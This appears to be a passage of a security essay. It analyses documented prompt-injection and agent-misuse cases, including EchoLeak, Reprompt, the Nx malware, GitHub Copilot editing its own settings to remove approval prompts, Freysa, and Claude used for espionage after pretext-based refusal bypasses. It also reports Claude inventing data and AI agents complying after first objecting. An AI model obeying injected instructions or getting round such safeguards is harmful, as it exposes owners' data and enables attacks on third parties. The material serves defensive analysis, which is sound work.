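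Willison at first welcomed the rule, but then objected that Meta's diagram marked an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things as "safe", even though such an agent can do harm without touching private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to them can change things only where little is at stake, such as in a sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but the developer still has to know in advance which systems matter, and may not recognize a shared project folder as sensitive until someone deletes it.

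Neither scheme covers a person who uses an agent to attack others. That person is the agent's legitimate user, so the attack needs no untrusted content. Meta lists help for attackers among the risks outside its rule, and also excludes less serious results of injection, such as false information in an agent's answer.

Checking agents one at a time can miss a chain that runs through several of them. Brodt and colleagues describe attacks in which one application stores hostile text that another later reads. Suppose a research agent browses the web and saves notes to the shared drive, but cannot access private data. The office assistant reads only internal documents, but it can access private data and send email. Each agent seems to have only two of the three capabilities, yet text from a hostile web page can reach the office assistant through the notes. It is a mistake to trust the notes just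 because a company agent wrote them.

### The probability of a whole chain

If a harm requires three steps and follows whenever all three succeed, its probability is

P(harm) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × P(s₃ given s₁ and s₂)

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ stand for the success of each step. After the first, each rate counts only the attacks that got through the earlier steps.

The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker writes 100 different hostile emails asking the office assistant for the salary letter, and the owner has to approve each outgoing message.

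| Step | Attacks that reach it | Attacks that pass | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter misses the email | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| The model follows the instruction | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| The owner approves the message | 10 | 6 | 60% |

The probability of theft for an email picked at random is 0.30 × ⅓ × 0.60 = 0.06, or 6%.

Suppose a laboratory tests the model on all 100 emails without the filter, and the model follows the same ten, a rate of 10%. Multiplying this by the other two rates gives 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.018, or 1.8%, less than a third of the true figure. The calculation assumes that the filter and the model fail independently, but both fail on these ten emails because they read like ordinary business letters. The same calculation can also overestimate the risk. If the filter caught those ten and missed 30 others, no theft would succeed, but the result would still be 1.8%.

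Approval rates raise the same problem. Most prompts Claude Code users approve are presumably harmless, so their high approval rate does not show how often they would approve a theft. Measuring that requires showing them a dangerous request. In a study that Willison reports, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their usual prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Even this rate might differ for commands that had already got past a model and a filter.

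Singhal and Ou similarly distinguish component metrics, which describe one part of a system on its own, from cumulative metrics, which also account for how the parts interact. Severity scores for software flaws are component metrics. They can contribute to an estimate for a whole network only when combined with a model of which exploits make others possible.

A second route to the same goal raises the attacker's overall chance of success. Suppose the attacker can also plant the instruction in a shared document, and this works 4% of the time. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.94 × 0.96), or about 9.8%. If they depend on the same model and the same owner, they probably tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the overall chance. It cannot fall below 6%, the chance of the better route alone, or exceed 10%, the sum of the two.

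Repeated attempts have a larger effect. If each email independently has a 6% chance of success, an attacker who sends ten has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94¹⁰). But resending an email that the filter always catches gains nothing. The chance of success may be higher than the formula predicts if the attacker learns from each failure, or lower if the attempts alert the owner.

CAISI's experiments show how far off the formula can be when it uses an average success rate. The centre tried five malicious tasks, including the ransom attack, on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, success within 25 attempts would be almost certain. But success rates differed widely between tasks, and repetition adds little to an attack that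 nearly always works or almost never does.

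## Documented attacks that turned an agent against its owner

CAISI ran its ransom attack in a simulation. Security researchers have carried out similar attacks on commercial agents, usually telling the developer before publishing. Most of the public record is therefore demonstrations against products in everyday use. Among the cases below, only the malware in the Nx software package was a crime. In the Freysa contest, a player took real money, but the organisers had invited people to try. The counterfactual test for each case is whether the harm would still have followed if a given bypass had failed.

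### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal information from it by sending an employee a single email. They reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May and disclosed it on 11 June. The flaw is known as EchoLeak and is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in a public catalogue of software flaws.

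*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It targeted a real product, but Microsoft knew of no use against customers. Three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none", according to GCVE's copy of the public record, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025).

The attacker had no account at the company and could not put questions to Copilot. The hostile email had to get past several controls in turn:

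1. **The injection filter.** Microsoft had a classifier that looked for prompt injections in incoming text. The email got past it because it read like a business request to the employee, not like an instruction to an AI system.
2. **The link filter.** When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email's instructions led it to place sensitive information inside a web address in its answer, so that opening the address would deliver the information to the attacker. A second filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link.
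3. **The browser's list of approved sites.** The employee would still have had to click the link. The researchers avoided this by having Copilot present the address as an image, which the program showing the answer tried to load automatically. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites. However, the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch content from other sites, and this service passed the request on.

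Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* counts four bypasses, treating the failure to remove the image as a separate one. The approved Teams service left a gap like the one in Claude Cowork, where an attacker could also use an approved destination.

Two other features of the email helped the attack, though neither defeated a control. The researchers wrote a long email on many topics because Copilot retrieves only messages that seem relevant to a question. McHugh notes that this made retrieval more likely. They also had Copilot leave the email out of its answer, so an employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

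The attack had to bypass both the injection filter and the link filter, because no data would have left the company if the first had caught the email or the second had removed the address. It could have worked without bypassing the browser rule, since an employee could still have sent the data out by clicking the link. Bypassing that rule made the theft more likely and harder to notice.

No report on EchoLeak describes the attacker having to overcome a refusal. Finding internal information and adding links to an answer are ordinary tasks for Copilot. Reddy and Gujral write that the attack achieved "full privilege escalation", meaning that an outsider's text reached internal data. Copilot could already read all the files involved, and no user account gained new permissions.

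Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the component with the flaw and that there was a small risk of altered data. The database's analysts assumed neither. Both rated the attack's complexity "low", although it took several bypasses in a row. The complexity rating reflects how reliably an attack works once someone has found it, so it is a poor guide to how many safeguards the attacker had to defeat.

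Customers did not have to do anything to receive the fix. Reddy and Gujral say Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content before the model reads it. They also recommend a "hard separation" between outside content and internal documents, for example by tagging outside text and telling the model never to follow instructions in it. Tagging is weaker than "hard separation" suggests, because it only makes the model less likely to follow those instructions. Removing the Teams service from the approved list would close a smaller gap, but the browser would enforce that restriction every time.

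*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar attack called ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to Gmail. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made the agent find sensitive data in the inbox and send it to the attacker by visiting a web address containing the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so a company that monitored only its own machines and browsers might have missed it. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August, and there is no evidence of a campaign against the public.

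### Reprompt

In January 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot. The victim only had to click a link to the genuine Copilot site. The link carried the attacker's instructions, which Copilot treated as if the user had typed them. Copilot's safeguard against leaking private data to outside addresses covered only the initial request, so a later one got through. The attacker's server could then send further instructions, so inspecting the original link would not have shown what data the attacker was after.

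Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published, and there were no reports of criminal use. The flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product in the EchoLeak case.

In the demonstration, Copilot withheld the data at first and then released it, which suggests that the theft would have failed if the safeguard had applied throughout. It is less clear whether this was a refusal bypass. It was one if the model itself declined the initial request, but a control bypass if separate software removed the data.

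### The Nx malware

Nx is a set of tools that programmers use to build software. In August 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in an automated workflow to steal a credential for publishing Nx packages, then released versions that contained malware. The malware searched each victim's computer for access tokens and other secrets, then published them in a new public repository under the victim's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code.

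The malware also checked whether the victim had installed the AI tools Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. It started any it found with approval prompts switched off and asked them to list files that might contain secrets. Because the malware ran under the victim's account, the tools had no obvious way to distinguish its request from the owner's.

Wiz, a security company that helped victims, found in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* that Claude rejected almost a quarter of interactions. Amazon Q, which runs on Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often.

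Many other runs failed for reasons unrelated to refusals. Almost a quarter of the Gemini interactions failed because the tool, by default, could open only files in its working folder. This restriction stopped about as large a share of Gemini attempts as refusals did of Claude attempts. Some tools had no credit or no valid login. Claude sometimes required approval for the setting that turns approval off. Other runs searched only the Nx folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, the AI tools helped the malware take data in fewer than a quarter of cases.

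GitGuardian's *the nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) reports a similar result from a different count. The malware targeted AI tools on 366 systems, and on 95 of them (26%) the tool wrote the list of files. GitGuardian believes that many of the tools refused, and some said so explicitly. But the 271 failures presumably include the login problems and folder limits that Wiz found, so they can't all be counted as refusals.

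The attacker rewrote the request during the attack, and Wiz identified three versions. One presented the search as authorised security testing, a common way of trying to bypass refusals. This seems to have backfired, because Wiz traced some of the refusals to that wording.

The AI tools contributed little to the theft. More than 1,700 users had secrets published, and the leaked data contained over 2,000 distinct working secrets. The malware took the GitHub tokens without using a model. In Wiz's sample, the AI search added more than 20,000 files from 225 users, but these held fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets, mostly for AI services and cloud platforms. If every AI tool had refused, the attacker would still have had the tokens needed for the next phase. In that phase, attackers used stolen tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts.

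GitHub took down the repositories that held the leaked secrets, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later. That fell to about 5% after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Before the bulk revocation, most of the affected organisations that Wiz contacted had not known about the leak, because the malware had published the data under employees' personal accounts, which the organisations' logs did not cover.

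### AI browsers

An AI browser contains an agent that can read and click on pages while its owner is logged in to email, code repositories and other services, so a single agent may have access to all of those accounts.

The 2026 case that looks most like a refusal bypass is a test by the security company LayerX. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that LayerX tested six AI browsers and browser plugins, including ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. A hostile web page used fictional framing to convince each agent that it was playing a game in which the usual rules did not apply. All six then copied a harmless text file, which stood in for login credentials, from the user's work repository and sent it to the attacker.

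LayerX concludes that the fiction removed the agents' safety limits. That is plausible, but showing it would require testing the same request without the game. Earlier tests found that browser agents carry out many harmful requests without any special wording, so some of the six might have handed over the file anyway. No other control seems to have restricted the agents' access to the repository. LayerX recommends that browsers ask the user before an agent reads from a logged-in account, which would protect the credentials even if the agent went along with the game.

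According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Anthropic released a patch that did not work. Three smaller companies, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, did not reply.

In July 2026, Manifold Security published an attack on Claude for Chrome that worked without having to persuade the model of anything. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that the extension runs any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks a button, but did not check that the click came from a person. Another extension in the same browser could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

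This attack involves no refusal bypass, and arguably no prompt injection, because the instructions belong to a task that Anthropic built. The control that failed was ordinary software. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a program, so a developer can check this without changing the model. Manifold rates the flaw as high severity by default, and as critical if the user has turned on a mode that lets Claude act without asking, because the reading then happens silently. The attack also requires the user to have installed a hostile extension, which is a substantial first step.

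Constantin groups this with three other disclosures from the same ten days and argues that all four share an underlying flaw. In one, an email planted instructions in an agent's memory. The other two did not take over an agent that someone was using. The models behaved normally in all four cases, which supports the view that refusals were not the problem. But the claim of a shared flaw goes too far, because neither a check for fake clicks nor a filter on incoming email would stop both kinds of attack.

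### Privilege escalation in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot's agent mode writes and runs code inside a programmer's editor. In 2025 it asked for approval before running commands, but it could create and change files in the open project without asking. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reports that one of these files contained the agent's own settings, including one that turned off all approval prompts.

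The attack began with an indirect injection, for example in a source file or a web page that the agent read. The injected text made Copilot change the setting and then run a command, which no longer needed approval. This gave the attacker control of the programmer's computer. In one demonstration Copilot opened the calculator, and in another it downloaded malware and connected the computer to a remote server that could send it further commands.

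This is privilege escalation in the strict sense, because the change to the settings file let Copilot run commands without the programmer's consent, which it could not do before.

If Copilot had been unable to change its settings, the hostile command would have produced an approval prompt. Without this bypass, the attack could have caused harm only if the programmer had mistakenly approved the command, as programmers sometimes do.

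The main version of the attack, which left the instructions in a comment, involved no reported refusal. Embrace The Red also tried a version whose instructions were invisible to the programmer. It worked several times, but the model often refused, and the editor usually displayed a warning about unusual characters. An attacker might therefore have needed a refusal bypass only to keep the instructions hidden.

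Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, replied that it was already tracking the problem and released a fix in August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and the researcher Ari Marzuk found the flaw independently. MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the official record for CVE-2025-53773, gives it a severity of 7.8 and lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12 as the fixed release. An attack requires some action by the user, according to the record, which lists no known exploitation.

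Protecting one setting would not have been enough, because Embrace The Red found other project files the agent could change with similar results, including files that configure other AI agents. The blog recommends that a person approve every change to a file. This would stop the attack if the programmer read each request, but it would also add many harmless requests to the ones users already approve with little attention. Requiring approval only for configuration files would add fewer requests, but the developer would have to identify all of those files. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* warns more generally that an injection can expose access tokens or confidential files, or run code without the user's explicit consent.

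An agent can also give an attacker access directly. Notebookcheck describes demonstrations from August 2026 by the security company Zenity, in which a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarise an inbox that contained one email prepared by the attacker. The agent then shared the user's entire Google Drive with the attacker, who also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. From then on, the attacker could open the Drive without the agent.

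Zenity's attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. Either the browser did not treat these steps as needing consent, which would call for a change to the software's rules, or the tester gave consent, which would call for clearer prompts. In a similar attack on Comet, a calendar invitation led the agent to a password manager. That attack also depended on the owner having left the password manager unlocked.

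### Freysa

Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency fund and was instructed never to give the money away. In a public contest in November 2024, players paid a fee for each message they sent it, and most of the fees went into the fund. Anyone who persuaded the agent to release the money could keep it. After 481 messages failed, one player succeeded and received about $47,000.

The winning message misrepresented the purpose of the agent's payment tool, so that releasing the money appeared consistent with the instructions. This was both a direct injection and a refusal bypass. The payment was unauthorised, but the agent already had permission to send money, and the player gained no new access to the fund.

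Freysa is the clearest case under the counterfactual test because the model's refusal was the only safeguard. While the refusal held, 481 messages failed to obtain a payment. The messages differed in many ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but there would have been no payment without the bypass.

The contest also shows the effect of repeated attempts. A refusal that works 481 times out of 482 would look strong in a test of single messages, but the one failure emptied the fund. A business would normally add a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, which would have stopped the payment whatever the player wrote. The organisers left out such controls to see whether persuasion alone could work. The case is two years old and is weak evidence of how well current models would resist the same message.

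### Calendar invitations and Google's assistant

In August 2025, Ben Nassi and colleagues published an attack on Google's Gemini assistant. The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions, which the assistant read when the victim later asked about upcoming events. In the demonstrations, the assistant switched on a boiler, opened a window in a smart home and started a video call that showed the victim.

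As far as is known, the researchers did not have to overcome a refusal. Google's assistant opens windows and starts calls whenever its owner asks, so the attack relied on actions it already performs. McHugh uses the attack as an example of "permission inheritance", in which an attacker who plants hostile text in one place can use the agent's access to reach other apps and devices. Because the assistant was connected to both the calendar and the windows, the researchers could use a calendar entry to open a window.

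The control that failed limited what an agent may do just after it reads outside content. Some agents set their plan before they read anything untrusted, so that an injection can't add new steps. An attacker can get around this by delaying the action. The injected text tells the agent to act when a condition is met in a later turn, such as an ordinary reply from the user. The software then treats the action as part of a new request from the user.

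Under the counterfactual test, the delay was necessary wherever this limit would have blocked the action without it. The strict rule that Dongol analysed would work better, because the delayed instruction would have no tool to call. But it would severely restrict a home assistant, which could not open a window for its owner after reading the day's calendar.

The team had told Google about the attack months before publication. In response, Google improved its detection of injections and added further confirmation requests before sensitive actions. It knew of no criminal use of the attack.

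### False error reports and coding agents

In June 2026 Tenet Security described an attack on programmers who use Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that an outsider could submit a false error report containing instructions that looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a programmer asked a coding agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent read the report and ran the attacker's code with all the programmer's permissions.

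Sentry has to accept error reports from the public because they come from software running on users' devices. A person reading a strange report might check whether the error had really occurred, but the agents generally did not.

Tenet says it confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets and succeeded 85% of the time with popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It also found at least 2,388 exposed organisations. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from alarming figures, and its single success rate does not show which agents were most at risk. Still, tests on real targets are better evidence than tests in a specially built environment.

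The attack did not have to bypass a refusal, because the programmer had asked the agents to fix errors and running commands is a normal part of that work. The agents ran the code even when they had orders to ignore untrusted data, because they did not recognise the report as untrusted. Conventional security software did not help either, since it detected only a programmer's usual tools running commands.

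A month later, Claude Code's auto mode resisted every injection in a test by Trajectory Labs. That test used different attacks, and auto mode adds a classifier, so its outcome doesn't necessarily contradict this result. A false repair instruction also resembles the disguised software package that worries Willison.

Tenet advises companies to find out which of their agents' tools return untrusted data and what prevents that data from triggering code. Requiring the programmer to approve every command would stop the attack only if the programmer could tell a false repair from a real one. Running the agent in a sandbox without the company's credentials would leave the attacker much less to steal, though the false report would be just as convincing.

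### Comparison of the cases

In the table, "none reported" means that public accounts describe no refusal that the attacker had to overcome.

| Case | Refusal bypassed? | Other control bypassed | Result | Real attack or demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | None reported | Injection filter, link filter, list of approved sites | Secret extraction | Demonstration |
| Reprompt, 2026 | Unclear | Safeguard against leaks, unless this was itself a refusal | Secret extraction | Demonstration |
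| Nx malware, 2025 | Attempted, with many refusals | Approval prompts | Secret extraction, mostly without AI | Real attack |
| LayerX's test of AI browsers, 2026 | Probably | None reported | Secret extraction | Demonstration |
| Claude for Chrome, July 2026 | No | Button that should respond only to the user | Agent reads private data | Demonstration |
| GitHub Copilot, 2025 | None reported in the main version | Approval prompts | Privilege escalation | Demonstration |
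| Freysa, 2024 | Yes | None | Unauthorised payment | Contest with real money |
| Calendar invitations, 2025 | None reported | Limit on acting after reading outside content | Unauthorised actions in the home | Demonstration |
| False error reports, 2026 | None reported | Conventional security software | Unauthorised code execution | Demonstration on real targets |

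## Documented attacks that used an agent as a tool against others

The Nx malware sent instructions to its victims' AI tools. Other attackers run their own agents against third parties, so the agents' permissions and approval prompts do not constrain the attackers.

### Espionage through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built an attack system around Claude Code and aimed it at roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

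Claude's training should make it refuse to break into a stranger's network, so the operators used deception to bypass its refusals. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also divided the attack into small tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Companies do hire testers to attack their systems, and the same work is a crime only if the target hasn't agreed to it. Claude apparently had no way to check this, and a model that refused everyone who claimed to be a tester would be useless to real testers.

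Once Claude had accepted the story, it searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from searching to breaking in and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

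Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, based on the pace, number and pattern of requests, but does not explain how it calculated the figure. The report also applies the figure to "tactical work" in one place and to total effort in another. The estimate is good evidence that the agent did most of the labour, but it does not measure how much the attack depended on the few decisions people made.

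Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle has probably shrunk as models have become more reliable.

The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then some of the intrusions had succeeded, and banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder already inside a network. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams.

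Outsiders cannot check much of this account. The report does not name the victims or give its grounds for blaming China. It also leaves out indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other organisations could use to look for the same intruders. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised that omission when the report appeared. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things that other users could not. Later cases make Tentler's objection less persuasive, but they do not confirm Anthropic's percentages.

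### The intrusion into Mexican government systems

In February 2026, the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that an unknown person had used Claude to break into Mexican government networks. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the thief took 150 gigabytes of data, including voter files, government employees' credentials and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million figure cannot be a count of living taxpayers.

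According to a news report quoted in the security writer Bruce Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. A refusal bypass is the most likely explanation, but a warning is weaker than a refusal, and the news reports do not establish how many requests Claude declined or what changed its response. The user had asked Claude to play a hacker, which may have helped. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) describes the case as a bypass of security guardrails, but that entry is an AI-generated summary and adds no evidence.

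Claude advised the operator as well as acting as an agent. In Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*, Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, says that Claude wrote thousands of reports in which it told the operator which systems to attack next and which credentials to use. A person therefore still carried out part of the attack.

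Gambit published a fuller report in April. According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, the intrusion affected nine government organisations and lasted from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, longer than the roughly one month given in the first accounts. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as well as Claude Code. The use of a second model complicates the counterfactual test, because if Claude had kept refusing, the attacker could have tried to move more of the work to GPT-4.1, and nobody knows whether that model would have accepted it.

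Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. It also said that Claude Opus 4.6, its newest model at the time, included tools to disrupt such misuse. Gambit, an outside company, worked from forensic material the attacker left behind, so it seems that Gambit rather than Anthropic's monitoring uncovered the campaign.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

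On 8 September 2026 Google's threat intelligence group published the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report on attackers' use of AI. In one case, a group that was probably seeking money broke into an organisation's cloud systems. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, reports that the group then combined an AI coding chatbot with written instructions to create a team of agents. The agents scanned for weaknesses and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, solving technical problems without an operator. The traffic came from the victim's own network addresses, so it looked legitimate.

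CyberInsider reports that the stolen credentials belonged to third parties. It adds that Google saw nothing new in the hacking techniques, only in the speed and how little the agents needed a person.

The published accounts do not show whether the group bypassed a refusal. Riley, CyberInsider and The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) neither name the model behind the chatbot nor mention a refusal. The group may have deceived a commercial model, or the model may have mistaken the work for routine maintenance and never objected. The chatbot could also have run on a downloaded model with weak safeguards. The case is good evidence of what agents can do for a thief, but not evidence that refusals failed.

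The attack was also not fully autonomous. The break-in happened before the agents were involved, and the accounts do not attribute it to AI. Google said in the same report that it had not yet seen criminals or spies run fully autonomous attacks against real targets. By 16 November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks, though the page also promotes Google's own defensive product. An older assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved.

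### The argument that refusals protect third parties

If the attacker controls the agent, a refusal seems to matter a great deal. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Some people who want to attack others lack the skill or the time to do it themselves.
2. An agent can supply both.
3. Permissions and approval prompts do not restrain these people, because they control them.
4. A model that refuses withholds its skill and labour.
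5. These people cannot easily get the same help from another model.
6. Refusals therefore prevent some attacks, and make others slower or more expensive.

Recent cases support the first two premises. At a conference in November 2026, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an espionage group's attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The group named the target, asked an AI agent for a way in and gave almost no further guidance. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a well-known type of flaw. The group already had plenty of skill, and the agent mainly saved it labour.

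An unskilled attacker may still get poor results. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, a ransom attack in which an agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and continued the attack. Crystal Morin of Sysdig, the company that uncovered it, thinks someone with no experience of such attacks could have done the same. But Aaron Walton of the security company Expel pointed out that the agent may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the victim's data could not be recovered. The attacker might have earned nothing, since a victim has little reason to pay for data that is gone.

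The third premise follows from the attacker's position. In the espionage campaign there were even approval points, but the attackers were the ones approving.

The fourth premise holds only while the model keeps refusing, and Claude stopped objecting in both the espionage case and the Mexican case. But these cases are a biased sample, because when a refusal makes someone give up, there is no intrusion to investigate and usually nothing to publish. Public incidents therefore show that refusals can fail but can't be used to estimate how often.

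### Open-weight models and resold access

The fifth premise is the weakest, because an attacker refused by one model can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or buy access to a commercial model from a reseller.

In November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers used software written for legitimate security testing, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which other programs send requests to a model. The harm to victims ranged from outages to intruders gaining control of their systems.

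Loui gave a similar account. CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents. With good supporting software, even an older open model such as DeepSeek can be a powerful tool. Loui said these models' safeguards are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who is refused can start a new session and try again.

The two substitutes weaken different protections:

| How the attacker reaches the model | Model's refusals | Provider's filters and monitoring |
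|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own account | Apply | Apply, and the provider can ban the account |
| Stolen or resold access | Apply | Apply, but the activity may appear under another customer's name |
| An open-weight model on machines the attacker controls | Often weak, and the attacker can retrain the model | Absent |

A model reached through resold access can therefore still refuse requests. Resold access helps attackers mainly because a ban does them little harm. Attackers who run an open-weight model themselves don't need a provider. The Hacker News reports that Google suspects a China-linked group of running one inside cloud systems the group had broken into, where no AI company could watch its requests.

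Attackers also steal AI credentials, which provide access that can be sold. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes a separate operation in which credentials for AI providers were the largest category of stolen data. The thief used Claude Code to troubleshoot and refine the collection.

The NCSC's statement is strong evidence that substitutes are good enough for many attacks. The NCSC does not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers, or why they chose them. If attackers chose open models because they were cheap, stricter refusals in commercial models were not why they left, and loosening those refusals would not bring them back. The NCSC also does not compare the damage these attackers did with what they could have done with the best commercial models.

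Substitutes may also be adequate because the targets were easy. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no capabilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The agents were faster, more thorough and cheaper to run. A well-defended target might require a stronger model, and the strongest public models are commercial.

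### Higher costs and exposed campaigns

Defenders of refusals can accept that substitutes exist and still argue that refusals are useful even if they don't stop every attacker. On this view, refusals slow attackers down and make their attacks less reliable, while account monitoring exposes some of those who get past them.

The best evidence that refusals make attacks harder is the effort attackers put into getting past them. The espionage group had to invent a cover story and hide the purpose of its tasks from the model. Google has also seen attackers pose as students or researchers. But a false identity takes little effort to invent and can be reused until the provider recognises it. In the Mexican case, refusals delayed the attack but did not prevent a large theft.

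Attackers' choice of models is more informative. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a toolkit that criminals advertised as custom-built AI for hacking. It ran on public models, including Gemini, whose safeguards had been bypassed. Stolen API keys supported this kind of activity. If open models had been as good and as easy to use, attackers would have had less reason to steal access to commercial ones. That finding dates from early 2026, though, and open models have improved since. The resellers in the NCSC's November statement suggest that some demand for commercial models remains.

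Monitoring has a better record. Besides the espionage campaign, it may have interrupted an attempt by another China-linked group to design an automated attack system with Gemini. Riley reports that the group never got beyond trying to build the system and that Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. The attempt might have failed anyway, but Google would have learned much less about it if the group had used a private model. Anthropic labels each group it tracks, and Malpedia, an online library of malware research, lists 37 of these labels under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. Some may refer to minor cases, and the count doesn't measure how many groups went unnoticed.

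The China-linked group that Google suspects of running its own model inside a victim's cloud may have wanted to avoid this scrutiny. Its choice is consistent with both sides of the dispute, since the group seems to have considered monitoring worth avoiding and found a way to do it. Victims can still detect attackers who avoid monitoring this way. The NCSC described current attack software as noisy and easy to detect, but warned that later versions might be stealthier.

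Refusals can also hinder the defence. Riley reports that some malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that AI security scanners would refuse to read the file and miss the harmful code in it. A scanner can avoid this if its software holds the file for inspection after a refusal.

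## Kill-chain models adapted from intrusion analysis

A kill chain is a model that lists the stages of an attack in order, so that defenders can see where to interrupt it. Security analysts were dividing intrusions into stages long before anyone attacked an AI agent or used one as a weapon. The best-known kill chain comes from the US defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and several groups have adapted it to applications built on language models. The original model came with the claim that a defender needs to interrupt only one stage to stop an attack. Whether this holds for agents depends on which stages an attack on an agent has.

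### The 2011 kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin's *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011) deals with well-funded groups that spend years trying to break into the same organisations, usually to steal secrets. Defenders at the time typically assumed that they should respond after a break-in and that a fixable flaw had caused it. Neither assumption helped much against attackers who kept coming back and used flaws nobody else knew about.

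The term "kill chain" comes from US military targeting, where the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The military calls this a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins and colleagues divided a computer intrusion into seven stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker researches and selects targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
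2. **Weaponisation.** The attacker packs malicious code into a file that looks harmless, such as a PDF.
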